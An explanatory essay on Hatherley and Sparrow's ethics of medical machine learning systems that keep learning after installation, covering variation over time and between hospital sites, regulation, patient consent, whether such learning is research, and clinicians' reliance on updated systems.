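# Hatherley and Sparrow on Medical AI That Keeps Learning: Variation over Time and between Sites

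## What it means for a medical system to vary over time and between sites

Hospitals use machine learning systems, which derive statistical rules from past cases, to estimate, for example, a patient's risk of sepsis or readmission. Some of these systems could keep learning from new patients' data after installation. In *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (2022), Joshua Hatherley and Robert Sparrow, then both philosophers at Monash University in Australia, ask what ethical problems that would bring. The *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association* published the article online in November 2022 and in an issue in 2023. The preprint they posted in April 2025 is the same article.

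The article is a tutorial for developers, regulators, medical informaticians and practising clinicians. It contains no new data, so its claims about what such systems will do rest on argument and other people's experiments. It also forms a chapter of Hatherley's doctoral thesis, *Data over dialogue* (2023), on the relationship between clinicians and patients. In the thesis, Hatherley explains that the subject seemed urgent because ethicists had written almost entirely about systems that stop learning before use. The few exceptions had mostly discussed the update problem, the question of how to regulate a product that changes after approval. The joint article argues more specifically that earlier writers knew a learning system would change over time but overlooked the differences that would develop between its copies. Elsewhere it says only that people recognise this variation "less often".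 This milder claim is probably safer, since the article includes no literature survey that could show earlier writers had missed the variation entirely.

Developers fix the parameters of a locked system before clinical use. These parameters are the numerical weights that turn a patient's data into an output. An adaptive system keeps adjusting its parameters as new data arrive. Hatherley and Sparrow abbreviate medical adaptive machine learning systems to MAMLS. When they wrote, the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, had approved only locked systems and was considering how it might approve adaptive ones.

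Adaptation is attractive because it can fit a system more closely to the people it serves, whether that is one patient or the population of one hospital. Researchers have built wearable and implanted devices that detect dangerous heart rhythms or predict seizures in people with drug-resistant epilepsy. An adaptive device could keep adjusting to changes in its wearer's physiology over a lifetime. A system that predicts which discharged patients will soon return could adapt to the patients of a particular hospital.

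Later evidence supports the hope that a system will work better at a hospital if it learns from that hospital's data. *FoMoH* (2025), an evaluation of large models for health records, includes a test in which a model trained on Stanford's records did consistently worse at Columbia University's medical centre than a model of the same design trained on Columbia's own. The two sets of records were very different, with Columbia's averaging 118.4 distinct events a year and Stanford's 28.6. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy*, a review by Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), describes a study in which fine-tuning, a round of further training on local data, helped a model that predicts hospital deaths keep its performance at new hospitals. But neither result involves learning that continues after installation, so a hospital might get much of the benefit by tuning a system once and then locking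 it.

### The two kinds of variation

Diachronic evolution occurs when one adaptive system changes over time, so that the same input can later give a different output. Synchronic variation occurs when copies of the same adaptive system, at different sites or in different patients, differ from each other at one time. Let $f_{s,t}(x)$ be the output that the copy at site $s$ gives for patient record $x$ at time $t$. Diachronic evolution has occurred at site A between times 0 and 1 if $f_{A,0}(x) \neq f_{A,1}(x)$ for some record $x$. Synchronic variation exists between sites A and B at time 1 if $f_{A,1}(x) \neq f_{B,1}(x)$ for some $x$.

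Any update can produce diachronic evolution, whatever data it uses. According to Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, synchronic variation requires that the copies receive separate updates, and that those updates use different data or the same data in a different order. Order matters because training usually adjusts the parameters in small steps, a few cases at a time, and each step starts where the last one ended. Data almost inevitably differ between hospitals. Hatherley and Sparrow list data collection policies, procedures, staff behaviour, computer infrastructure and patient demographics, all of which affect the data a copy learns from. Developers can prevent divergence by having all the copies learn together, for instance through federated learning, which trains one shared model across several sites without moving their data.

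In an invented example, hospitals A and B install identical copies of a system that estimates the risk of a complication, and both treat patients whose estimated risk is at least 15 percent. On the first day, both copies give a certain patient record a risk of 12 percent, so neither hospital would treat. Each copy then learns from its own hospital's patients for a year. For the same record, the copy at A now returns 18 percent and the copy at B returns 9 percent. The changes from 12 to 18 at A and from 12 to 9 at B are both diachronic evolution, though only the change at A would alter what a doctor does. The difference between 18 and 9 at the end of the year is synchronic variation, and it means the patient would get treatment at A but not at B. The example doesn't show which hospital is right, because the true risk could be 18, 9, or still 12 percent.

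Either kind of variation can occur without the other. If both copies had moved to 18 percent, the system would have evolved without differing between the sites. If each hospital tunes its copy before first use and then locks it, the copies differ from the first day but never evolve. Strictly speaking, those locked copies are not adaptive systems, but a patient who moves between the hospitals faces the same discrepancy.

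### What the two notions leave out

Dataset shift is a mismatch between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Hatherley's examples include a hospital that replaces its record-keeping software, a neighbourhood that gentrifies, and a celebrity's diagnosis that sends many more people to the doctor with the same worry. The model need not change in any of these cases. A locked model under dataset shift still returns the same output for the same record, but it is wrong more often. Dataset shift is a reason to update a model, and the update brings about diachronic evolution.

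A locked model can also be less accurate at one hospital than at another because the patients differ. This is not synchronic variation either, because the model computes the same function everywhere and would give the same output for the same patient record at both hospitals.

Copies can also be equally accurate on average but disagree about individual patients, because they make errors on different people. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, measured how large such disagreements can get by retraining several kinds of model 100 times each on samples of 500 simulated patients. Average accuracy hardly differed between the kinds (72.4 to 73.8 percent). Yet for patients whose true risk was between 40 and 50 percent, the central 95 percent of a neural network's estimates spanned 49 percentage points across retrainings,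 compared with 26 points for logistic regression, a much simpler method. With 5,000 training patients, the spans fell to about 15 and 8 points.

Miller and Blume also kept the training data the same and changed only the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training cases. With 500 patients, the neural network's estimates still spanned about 14 points. They describe this as comparable to the effect of fresh data, which seems too strong given that fresh data produced a span of 49 points. Still, the result shows that two hospitals could train networks on identical records and get different advice for the same patient. Different estimates don't always lead to different advice, however. In data from a trial of heart attack treatments, much of the networks' variation was among high-risk patients, whose estimates were well above the 7 percent threshold for action.

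Hatherley and Sparrow's arguments about clinical interpretation and consent require only that two versions or copies of a system treat the same record differently. In that case, a clinician's experience with one may not be a reliable guide to the other, even if their average accuracy is identical. The argument about equity requires that one copy serve its patients worse than another serves theirs. Divergence can lead to this but doesn't have to, and a locked model can produce the same inequality even though its copies are identical. Evidence that copies disagree about individual patients would therefore support the worry about interpretation but do little to support the worry about equity.

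### How continued learning can go wrong

A system that keeps learning can pick up misleading associations after its approval. Hatherley and Sparrow illustrate this with a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as low risk. The correlation was real, because hospitals tended to send these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept more of them alive. Using the model to decide who could go home would have put them in danger. This model was not adaptive, and researchers caught the error before anyone relied on it. The case shows how such an error arises, but Hatherley and Sparrow are extrapolating when they claim that one could arise on a ward with nobody looking.

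The extrapolation is reasonable, because an adaptive system can help create the misleading data. Its warnings prompt treatment, the treatment changes outcomes, and those outcomes enter the next round of training. Guan, Bates and Zhou report a study of such feedback loops on intensive care records, in which repeated updates could raise the rate of false alarms while the model's AUC looked stable. AUC, a standard summary of accuracy, is the chance that a model ranks a patient who has the condition above one who does not; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

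Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier learning when a model trains on new data. Adjusting to new cases can overwrite parameters the model relied on for older ones, and performance can drop suddenly. Partial remedies include replay, which mixes stored cases into each new round of training, and elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks. *A Domain Incremental Continual Learning Benchmark for ICU Time Series Model Transportability* (2026) tests these methods on intensive care models that move from hospital to hospital. Combining the two worked better than using either alone on some of the prediction tasks, but not all.

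The remaining danger is deliberate attack. Someone who tampers with an input to a locked system, for example by altering a scan, corrupts one output, whereas someone who adds false records to the data an adaptive system learns from can corrupt every output from then on. Security researchers call this data poisoning. Hatherley and Sparrow draw the contrast a little too sharply, since an attacker can also poison a locked system's training data before release. But that exposure ends when training ends, and the developer and regulator can then test the finished product, while an adaptive system remains exposed for as long as it keeps learning.

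### What retraining does to predictions about individuals

Hatherley and Sparrow had no measurements of diachronic evolution in patients' data. *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) provides some. The researchers used four American datasets on type 1 diabetes, with about 11,300 weekly observations of 496 people under the age of 20, most of them children. The model predicted high-risk weeks, meaning those with more than three episodes of blood glucose staying above 250 mg/dL for at least three hours. The researchers divided each dataset into six chronological batches and compared four policies as the batches came in: retrain from scratch on all past data, retrain on the latest batch only, retrain on a random sample of past data, or keep the first model unchanged. To compare versions fairly, they also set aside a tenth of the patients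 and ran every successive version on their data.

Updating helped on average. Full retraining and random sampling reached an AUC of 0.64 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 to 0.62 for the other two policies. Full retraining was also the most stable, scoring 0.07 to 0.08 on an index of disagreement among models trained on resampled data, compared with 0.11 for retraining on the latest batch. Between successive versions, 0 to 7 percent of predictions switched between high and low risk. Models that performed about equally well at the same stage disagreed much more, on roughly 20 to 32 percent of predictions.

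Flips were more common in some groups of patients than in others. Bilionis and colleagues counted a patient's predictions as unstable if more than a fifth of them flipped. By this measure, predictions were unstable for 5.4 percent of patients from lower-income households and 3.6 percent from higher-income ones, 4.2 percent of older children and 1.3 percent of younger ones, and 5.2 percent of girls and 4.2 percent of boys. In a sample of 496, one percentage point is only a handful of children, so the gap between girls and boys in particular is weak evidence of a real difference.

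Retraining on the latest batch had mixed effects on fairness, although Bilionis and colleagues report that it consistently widened the disparities between groups. In their averages, the gap between older and younger children in the share of truly high-risk weeks that the model caught was 0.17 under this policy and 0.12 under full retraining. But the gap between the sexes was 0.13 under latest-batch retraining, the smallest of the four policies, and 0.21 when the model was left alone, the largest. The researchers also tried having the system withhold its prediction for unusual patients, which generally made the remaining predictions more accurate and stable but left more patients from lower-income households without a prediction.

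These figures come from a simulation on old data with a weak predictor. The team used logistic regression, partly because it was the most stable of the methods they tried. Given what Miller and Blume found, a neural network would probably have flipped more.

### Copies that differ between hospitals

There is less direct evidence of synchronic variation. The closest case in practice is a sepsis model from Epic Systems, an American supplier of health record software. Hundreds of hospitals use its second version, which gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. Each health system can tune its own copy on local records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated four such copies across 227,091 hospital encounters. The AUC ranged from 0.82 at the University of Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland.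 The score at which a copy caught 60 percent of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and between 29 and 37 at the other three. If all four set their alarms to catch that percentage, a score of 20 would raise an alarm only at Michigan.

The study cannot show whether synchronic variation caused these differences in performance, because each copy scored only its own hospital's patients and every site had tuned its copy, which left no untuned one for comparison. Wong and colleagues attribute the differences largely to the patients and to local workflow. The two sites with weaker performance were tertiary centres, where sepsis tended to begin later and in more complicated cases.

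A locally tuned copy does not necessarily keep learning. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) describe in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* how the Mass General Brigham hospitals trained their own copy of the Epic model on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023, then left it unchanged throughout their test of it in 2024.

In *Learning a Continuous Sepsis Severity Score Without Hour-by-Hour Supervision*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained sepsis severity models separately on records from a Boston hospital and from Emory Healthcare in Georgia, then ran both sets of models on the same patients. The median correlation between the two sites' scores over a patient's stay was 0.54 for the Boston patients and 0.59 for the Emory patients, compared with 0.92 and 0.90 for models from the same institution. For about one patient in seven or eight, the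 two sites' scores tended to move in opposite directions. Copies of one product would presumably stay closer together, at least for a while, because they start from the same parameters, which these models did not.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared locally tuned copies of one clinical product on the same patients. We can therefore only guess how much such copies differ in use, though the results from Boston and Emory suggest that the differences are probably sometimes large enough to matter.

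## Regulation, informed consent and the question of research

Regulators designed their approval procedures for products that do not change after approval, such as drugs. In *Science* in 2019, Babic, Gerke, Evgeniou and Cohen asked what a regulator should do about a medical AI system that could keep learning after it passed review. The regulator can authorise only the version it examined, or it can let the maker sell a system that will change. This is the update problem. According to Hatherley and Sparrow, the first option gives up much of what continued learning could do for patients, while the second exposes patients to risks that develop after the review.

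In a 2019 discussion paper, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed an algorithm change protocol for medical AI that keeps learning, and it developed the idea in a 2021 action plan. A maker would submit the protocol with its application, stating how the system would change, how far it could change and how the maker would control the risks. The system could then learn within those limits without the maker having to go back to the agency. Hatherley and Sparrow complain, as earlier critics had, that the FDA said little about how anyone would monitor these systems in practice, and even suggested that makers could do it themselves.

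### What the rules now allow

The 2019 discussion paper introduced the algorithm change protocol as one part of a larger document, the predetermined change control plan. In a plan, a maker sets out which changes it may make to a device and how it will test each one, and the FDA reviews the plan in advance. Congress gave these plans a basis in law in December 2022, about six weeks after Hatherley and Sparrow's article appeared online. The FDA's current guidance on them is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued that August. It replaced guidance of the same title (2024). Both versions are non-binding, and makers can choose whether to submit a plan.

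The 2024 text explicitly covers continuous learning, meaning changes that software makes automatically. It also covers local learning. A maker should state whether a change will be the same on every device or differ between clinical sites or patients, and if it will differ, which local conditions justify that. The label should describe the version the user has, including any site-specific changes. In its account of the current version, the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) lists the same two questions: whether changes are automatic or manual, and whether they are global or local. The FDA's text therefore now covers synchronic variation, although it does not use the term.

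The FDA recommends that a plan contain a small number of specific changes that the maker can verify, all within the device's original intended use. For automatic updates, it suggests "boundaries or guardrails" on the range of change. The maker sets acceptance criteria beforehand and tests each new version on data kept out of training. If a version fails and the maker cannot trace the failure to something outside the plan, the maker should record the failure and withhold the update. Departing from the plan can make the device illegal to sell.

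It is unclear whether the FDA has authorised any device that learns continuously. At a webinar in January 2025, FDA staff confirmed that the guidance applies to such devices and urged makers to discuss automatic updates with the agency before applying, but they mentioned no authorised example. They worked through a more conventional hypothetical case, in which a maker retrained an imaging system, checked that it was still as accurate and then released the new version.

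The European Union's AI Act (2024) takes a similar approach. A maker must put a high-risk system through a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the maker did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the maker determined in advance and documented in the original assessment are not substantial modifications. A hospital's copy could therefore diverge from the others without a new assessment, provided the maker had planned for it.

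In *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models in healthcare*, Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026) write that medical AI will probably fall into the high-risk class of the EU AI Act, and they give August 2027 as the end of the Act's phase-in. That date may no longer hold, because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk duties for products such as medical devices until August 2028.

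The complaint about self-monitoring still applies, because the FDA expects makers to track the safety and performance of their own devices as they change. Rotalinti and colleagues, who report the consensus of an expert group hosted by the UK's medicines regulator, describe the same arrangement more generally. Makers are mainly responsible for monitoring, and regulators rely on audits and reporting duties instead of watching devices continuously. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI*, say that the American plans deal well with changes a maker intends but offer less structure for unplanned changes, which they consider the most likely to cause harm.

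### Whether each copy needs its own monitoring

Hatherley and Sparrow argue that synchronic variation gives regulators more to monitor. A regulator could follow a single product if a system only evolved over time, but should monitor each copy if the copies diverge. The expense could discourage companies from developing such systems. Hatherley and Sparrow add that the more copies there are, the more likely one is to go catastrophically wrong and damage support for all of them.

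The point about numbers is correct but incomplete. Suppose 300 hospitals each have a copy, and each copy has an independent 1 percent chance of going badly wrong in a year. The chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95 percent. If all 300 hospitals shared one version with the same 1 percent chance, a failure would affect every hospital at once. The expected number of hospitals affected is three in both cases. Letting the copies diverge makes some failure almost certain but confines each one to a single hospital, which is worse for the technology's reputation but not obviously worse for patients.

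To save money, a regulator could inspect only a sample of sites. This would show how well the copies perform on average, but it is a poor way to find a few bad ones. If three of the 300 copies have gone wrong and the regulator inspects 30 at random, it will miss all three about 73 percent of the time.

Limits on permitted change are more promising. If every copy has to pass an automatic test before each update takes effect, checking another copy takes little extra work, which removes much of the burden that Hatherley and Sparrow fear. But the test cases are hard to choose. A copy that has adapted well to an unusual population may do badly on a national set of cases, and a copy that serves its own hospital poorly may pass. Local test cases would solve this, but a small hospital has few of them, and Lee and colleagues point out that the true outcome is often known only after a delay.

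Testing before an update also cannot catch changes in the hospital itself. Rotalinti and colleagues describe a breast screening system whose recall rate tripled after a software update to the mammography equipment, although the AI model was locked and had not changed. The site still needed monitoring. This suggests that Hatherley and Sparrow are right to want monitoring at each site, but that divergence is not the main reason for it.

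Once copies of a model diverge, evidence from one site is a less reliable guide to how the model works at another. Identical copies share any fault in the model, and one correction can fix them all, but copies that have learned separately may not share a fault or respond to the same correction. Each copy therefore needs its own checks, which the hospital or the maker could carry out and the regulator could audit, using the kind of thresholds Rotalinti and colleagues propose. A small decline in performance would trigger a warning and a larger one would require action, with stricter limits for systems where a missed case is dangerous. The group also warns that methods for updating models safely and transparently are "still immature".

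### Consent to treatment by a changing system

Hatherley and Sparrow start from the ordinary rule that patients should know a treatment's material risks before consenting to it. When an adaptive system helps deliver the treatment, those risks can depend on the system's version and the site. A patient may face different risks when returning for the same procedure a year later, or when moving to a hospital with another copy of the system. Standard information about the treatment may therefore be insufficient, and patients may need to know about the particular copy used in their care. But makers may be unable to state that copy's risks, because the copies keep changing and machine learning systems are often opaque.

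The argument applies only to systems that help carry out treatment, such as surgical robots or, hypothetically, AI-guided radiotherapy. Hatherley and Sparrow largely exempt decision support because clinicians do not usually have to tell patients which technologies informed a recommendation. This custom is a weak basis for the distinction, since software that recommends an operation can expose a patient to as much risk as a robot that helps perform it. *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* (Spector-Bagdady and London, 2025) cites Cohen's view that the legal duty to disclose the use of AI is probably strongest when the doctor lacks good reason to believe its recommendation. This view also counts against the exemption, because a doctor might well lack good reason to believe a copy that has changed since it was last tested.

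Even for treatment, varying risks do not necessarily leave patients with too little information to consent. Patients already consent to operations whose risks vary with the surgeon and the hospital. A maker could state a range, for example that serious complications occur in 1 to 2 percent of operations under any version its plan permits. If no reasonable patient would decide differently at 1 percent than at 2 percent, the difference is not material, and the range is enough. It would not be enough if it were very wide, or if a new version caused a different kind of injury rather than a different rate of the same one. Hatherley and Sparrow do raise the possibility of different kinds of risk, which is harder to handle with ranges.

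The range also has to be true, and on this point the argument is stronger than its emphasis on opacity suggests. A maker can count complications without understanding why they happen, but it may have too few patients for each version. If 30 patients have had an operation under a new version and none has had a serious complication, the true rate could still be almost 10 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes about 300 operations without a serious complication. A hospital that performs 30 operations a month and updates its own copy monthly will never collect that much evidence about any version. The maker could combine results from different versions and hospitals, but only if it had good reason to think the copies were similar. Consent to a range therefore depends on effective limits on change, which is again a problem for the regulator.

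Spector-Bagdady and London offer a broader reason not to expect much from disclosure. Consent forms have become so long that patients rarely read or understand them, and patients often have to accept the terms or go elsewhere. Some AI is also built into the care environment, such as automatic sepsis warnings, which neither patients nor clinicians can usually opt out of. In their view, consent cannot make up for weak evidence, so a health system must first establish that a tool is safe, effective and equitable, and only then ask which uses call for a patient's choice. This implies that in Hatherley and Sparrow's worst case, where nobody can state the risks of the current version, a hospital should not offer the treatment as routine care, however candid the consent form. Doctors do sometimes ask people to accept risks that nobody can yet state with confidence, but usually as part of research.

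### Whether continued learning is research

Hatherley and Sparrow took up that possibility with two Monash colleagues, Justin Oakley and Chris Bain, in *Should the Use of Adaptive Machine Learning Systems in Medicine Be Classified as Research?* (Sparrow, Hatherley et al. 2024). They argue that there is a strong prima facie case for classifying this use as research. They start from the Belmont Report, the 1978 American statement of research ethics, which defines clinical practice as intervention designed solely to benefit the individual patient, and research as activity designed to test a hypothesis and contribute to generalizable knowledge.

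Sparrow and colleagues' simplest argument is that continued learning is essentially the same process as initial training. If collecting patients' data to train a model is research, as McCradden and co-authors had argued, then continuing to collect it after installation is research too. They also argue that the learning must be for the sake of other patients, because a patient would usually get the same benefit from a system that did not learn from their data. It can be hard to say what hypothesis a neural network is testing, but they reply that people who demand explanations from these systems already assume that the systems contain knowledge about the world.

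The remaining argument is that a patient whose data improve the system enters a relationship with its designers, who aim to improve the model rather than to care for that patient. Makers profit when their systems improve, so they may encourage doctors to use a system on patients who do not need it, particularly those with rare conditions that make their data valuable. They may also want to exclude patients who could benefit but whose data would be unhelpful. Extra tests to supply the system with data could also burden patients, though Sparrow and colleagues admit that this is somewhat speculative.

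Hatherley and Sparrow make an exception for devices that learn only for their own wearer, such as an implant that adjusts its seizure predictions to one person over many years. This learning is meant to benefit the patient rather than to produce general knowledge. The exception no longer applies if the maker uses the results to improve anyone else's device.

An opponent could accept that these systems learn but deny that the learning is research. They could call it part of a "learning healthcare system", in which a hospital gathers knowledge as a normal part of giving care. Some ethicists think that how much oversight an activity gets should depend on its risks and burdens, whatever its label. Sparrow and colleagues reply that relabelling the learning would not remove its burdens or conflicts of interest, and that other ethicists want research-style protocols for some learning activities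 anyway. An opponent could also call the learning "quality improvement", which aims at immediate improvement in a particular setting and which many institutions exempt from research review. Sparrow and colleagues reply that adaptive systems carry more risk than quality improvement and usually produce more general knowledge.

They concede, however, that quality improvement is a more plausible description when a system learns from one site's patients to improve those patients' care. The concession is awkward because separate learning at each site produces synchronic variation. The more a copy adapts to its own hospital, the less its knowledge generalises, and the weaker this part of the case for calling the learning research. Yet these locally adapted copies cause the problems with monitoring and consent that the 2022 article describes. Sparrow and colleagues then rely on risk and on the changed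 relationship with patients, which may justify oversight but do not show that the activity fits the Belmont definition.

If Sparrow and colleagues are right, an ethics committee would have to review the use of an adaptive system, and patients would normally have to give written consent. This would apply even to the diagnostic systems that the 2022 article had largely exempted from consent, because patients would be taking part in research. Hospitals often use diagnostic tools without formal consent, so having to obtain it could make some adaptive versions impractical. Sparrow and colleagues allow that a committee might waive consent, accept it orally or treat consent to clinical use as covering the research. For now, they would let committees decide case by case.

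American regulators have partly left the matter open too. In its 2024 guidance, the FDA asks makers whether their data collection complies with the rules that protect human subjects. At the 2025 webinar, someone from an ethics committee asked whether clinical studies under an authorised plan would be exempt from the rules on investigational devices. The FDA answered that it would depend on the case, that most such studies would probably not count as posing significant risk, and that makers might still have to work with ethics committees.

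The argument from initial training is weaker than it seems, because contributing data to the next version of a system is different from receiving care from a version that has had little testing. Developers often train models on old records without asking each patient, and Sparrow and colleagues note that American privacy law permits research on de-identified data without the patient's authorisation. If continued learning only involved contributing data, light oversight might be enough. The stronger reason for treating a patient as a research subject is exposure to an untested update, which the patient faces whether or not the system learns from them.

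Medical training provides another counterexample. Junior doctors learn from the patients they treat and apply the lessons to later ones, but nobody calls this research. Anthony Weiss, chief medical officer of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, makes the comparison in a commentary that Mitchell (2024) summarises in *How Should We Regulate Adaptive Machine Learning Systems In Medicine*. Weiss would treat an adaptive system as a learning healthcare provider and supervise it as senior doctors supervise trainees. Each copy would then at least have a supervisor on site. But unlike a trainee, an adaptive system has a manufacturer that profits from every additional patient, and a hospital would need a way to tell when its copy had changed for the worse.

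*Adaptive Medical Machine Learning Models Should Not Be Classified as Perpetual Research* (Aquino and Carter 2024) calls for new forms of regulation instead. The difficulty with perpetual research is that a study normally ends, after which researchers report what they found and doctors decide whether to adopt it, whereas a system that never stops learning would make every future patient a research subject. Two other commentaries in the same journal issue also discuss how to oversee these systems. Andreas Kuersten's calls for evaluating them "prudently", and *Adaptive Machine Learning as Research* (2024) asks in its subtitle, "Does the Cure Fit the Disease?" There is reason to doubt that it does, because ethics committees are good at judging a proposed study and its consent form but are not equipped to notice that a model has deteriorated at one hospital since its last update.

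Sparrow and colleagues suggest a way to bring the research to an end. Makers could let a limited set of devices keep learning, then pass the results on to all the other devices. Only the people who use the learning devices would be enrolled as research subjects, so most patients would get some of the benefit without becoming subjects. But the devices in ordinary use would be locked between releases, so this would solve the problem mainly by giving up continuous learning in routine care.

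## How far clinicians can rely on a system that changes

Even if makers release new versions only at intervals, clinicians must work out how much to trust each one. Hatherley and Sparrow argue that patients benefit from a system only if clinicians practise calibrated reliance, which means giving each output as much weight as the system's reliability in that case warrants. Clinicians learn how much weight to give largely by working with a particular system. If the system changes, or they move to a hospital with a different copy, their experience may mislead them. They usually can't correct the mistake by inspecting the system, because its workings are opaque.

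Clinicians can rely on a system too little or too much. Alert fatigue occurs when staff see the same kind of alert so often that they stop responding, and eventually ignore one that matters. Automation bias is the tendency to treat a computer's output as a substitute for looking carefully. An update can lead to either mistake by making sensible habits outdated. Suppose only one in 20 of a ward's sepsis alarms is genuine, and staff learn to give each a quick glance. If continued learning makes one in four genuine, a quick glance is no longer enough. If the alarm later becomes less accurate, staff who have come to trust it will rely on it too much.

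Clinicians need feedback to relearn how far to trust a system that has changed. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) studies people who make a decision alone, revise it after seeing an AI prediction, then find out who was right and adjust their trust. In a hospital, finding out can take a long time. A radiologist may not learn for two years that a mammogram contained a cancer, and by then a system updated monthly would have gone through 24 versions.

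Hatherley and Sparrow concede that clinicians already cope with variation. Diagnostic tools and treatments change all the time, and doctors who work at several hospitals get used to differences in how equipment is set up. They reply that adaptive systems may change faster than clinicians can follow. They cite no measurement of that speed, which is partly up to the maker, who can hold updates back. But even conventional software can change quickly. *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays*, a study of tuberculosis software, found that new versions outperformed old ones but arrived rapidly, could involve large changes to the neural network and were released worldwide.

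### Effects on the consultation

A doctor who doesn't know what changed in a system's last update may struggle to explain a recommendation that relied on it. Hatherley and Sparrow are particularly concerned about counterfactual information, such as which test result would have led to different advice, because patients may need it to share in the decision. They add that this difficulty remains even when the doctor is justified in relying on the system and can tell the patient so. A locked system can be just as hard to explain, but with a system that changes, a returning patient might also ask why the advice is different when nothing about the patient has changed.

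Earlier researchers called the computer a "third party in the room", because doctor and patient spend much of a consultation looking at it. Hatherley and Sparrow expect that a system whose outputs change will draw even more of doctors' and patients' attention. Doctors may also have to collect more data to keep the system learning, which would use up some of the time AI is supposed to free for patients.

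Hatherley and Sparrow also imagine doctors choosing what to enter to steer the system, as people do with recommendations on Spotify or Netflix. A doctor tired of false alarms might leave borderline results out of the record. This is speculation, but the incentive is plausible. It would be strongest where a copy learns only from its own site, because a few doctors could noticeably shift a copy that learns from one small clinic but would have little effect on a model that learns from hundreds of hospitals.

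### Update opacity

Hatherley develops the argument about interpretation in the 2025 article on dataset shift and updating. Update opacity exists when experts cannot say, on inspection, why the current version of a model gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. It differs from training opacity, the inability to say how the training data produced the model's parameters. It is a subtype of inference opacity, the inability to say why a model gives a particular output for a particular input, but it concerns the relation between two versions rather than a single version.

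Hatherley describes two cases. In one, a doctor enters findings a, b and c for a patient and the system returns diagnosis x, which the doctor accepts. After an update, the doctor enters the same findings for a second patient, who is identical in every relevant respect, and the system returns y. In the other case, the doctor gets x at one hospital, travels to another whose copy of the system has learned from different patients, and gets y from the same inputs. The doctor already had to weigh the system's diagnosis against their own, and now also has to decide between two diagnoses from the same product.

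In the first case, the doctor may assume that the newer answer is better, although Hatherley points out that an update does not guarantee this. In the second, neither copy is newer, so the doctor lacks even that rule of thumb. Strictly, the definition of update opacity does not cover the second case, because it compares a current version with a previous one. But the doctor faces the same problem, and the definition would be easy to widen.

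The cases also make the disagreement easier to notice than it would usually be, because real patients are rarely identical and a doctor would have to remember the earlier one. More often, the doctor would go on trusting the system in cases where it had become less reliable. Hatherley's more practical worry is that a user's mental model, meaning their working sense of when to accept the system's advice, becomes outdated in this way.

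### What an update does to a team

The original evidence comes from *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019). Online workers played a game in which they judged, with an AI system's recommendations, whether products on a simulated assembly line were defective. The researchers compared compatible updates, which preserved what users had learned about the system's errors, with updates that introduced new errors. An update that made the AI more accurate could still make the team worse if the AI made new errors in cases where users had learned to trust it. Performance recovered as users learned the new pattern of errors. In separate tests on three high-stakes prediction tasks, the researchers found that standard training methods did not produce compatible updates.

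Their compatibility score is the fraction of the cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Suppose that out of 1,000 cases the old version gets 850 right and the new one 900, with 790 right in both. The score is

$$C = \frac{790}{850} \approx 0.93.$$

The new version corrects 110 old errors but makes 60 new ones, all in cases where users had reason to trust the system. A score of 0.93 is also only slightly higher than we would expect if the two versions' errors were unrelated. The new version is right 90 percent of the time, so it would then get about 90 percent of the old version's successes right.

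Suppose a team of clinicians knows exactly which 850 of 1,000 cases the old version gets right. They accept its advice in those cases and decide the other 150 themselves, getting 80 percent of them right, so the team is right in 970 cases. If they keep the same habits after the update, the advice they accept is right in only 790 cases, and the team is right in 790 + 120 = 910. Once they have learned the new version's errors, they are right in 980. The update therefore lowers the team's accuracy by six percentage points during relearning and leaves it one point above the original level afterwards. It takes six cases handled with the new habits to make up for each one handled with the old. If another update arrives before the team has made up the loss, it may never see a net benefit.

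No real clinician knows a system's errors this well, and the loss depends on that knowledge. Clinicians who accepted every output would go from 850 correct cases to 900 without any loss. The players in the experiment could learn the AI's errors through repeated rounds with quick feedback, which clinicians seldom get. The experiment shows that a team can perform worse with a better model, but not how often this happens in hospitals.

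A comparison of two versions of Transpara, a commercial mammography system, shows how much an update can change for individual patients. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on 117,709 past examinations from Norway. The system scores each examination from 1 to 10, and a 10 means high risk. The new version was more accurate overall, with an AUC of 0.928 compared with 0.908 for the old one.

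| Cancers | Total | Scored 10 by old version | Scored 10 by new version | Scored 10 by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 737 | 642 | 689 | 631 |
| Diagnosed later, within two years | 200 | 90 | 89 | 66 |

If a score of 10 counts as a correct answer for these cancers, the compatibility score is 0.98 for those found at screening but only 0.73 for those diagnosed later. The number of later cancers with a score of 10 fell only from 90 to 89, but 24 lost that score and 23 others gained it. For 20 of those 24, both radiologists had judged the mammogram negative at the time, so the AI's score might have been the only warning.

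However, the share of examinations scored 10 that involved a cancer hardly changed, from about 6.1 percent with the old version to 6.2 percent with the new one. A radiologist could keep relying on what they had learned about how often a 10 means cancer, but might be misled by what they had learned about which kinds of cancer the system catches. The study did not test how radiologists would respond. Neither version was adaptive, since the manufacturer released both as finished products.

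### Whether proven reliability is enough

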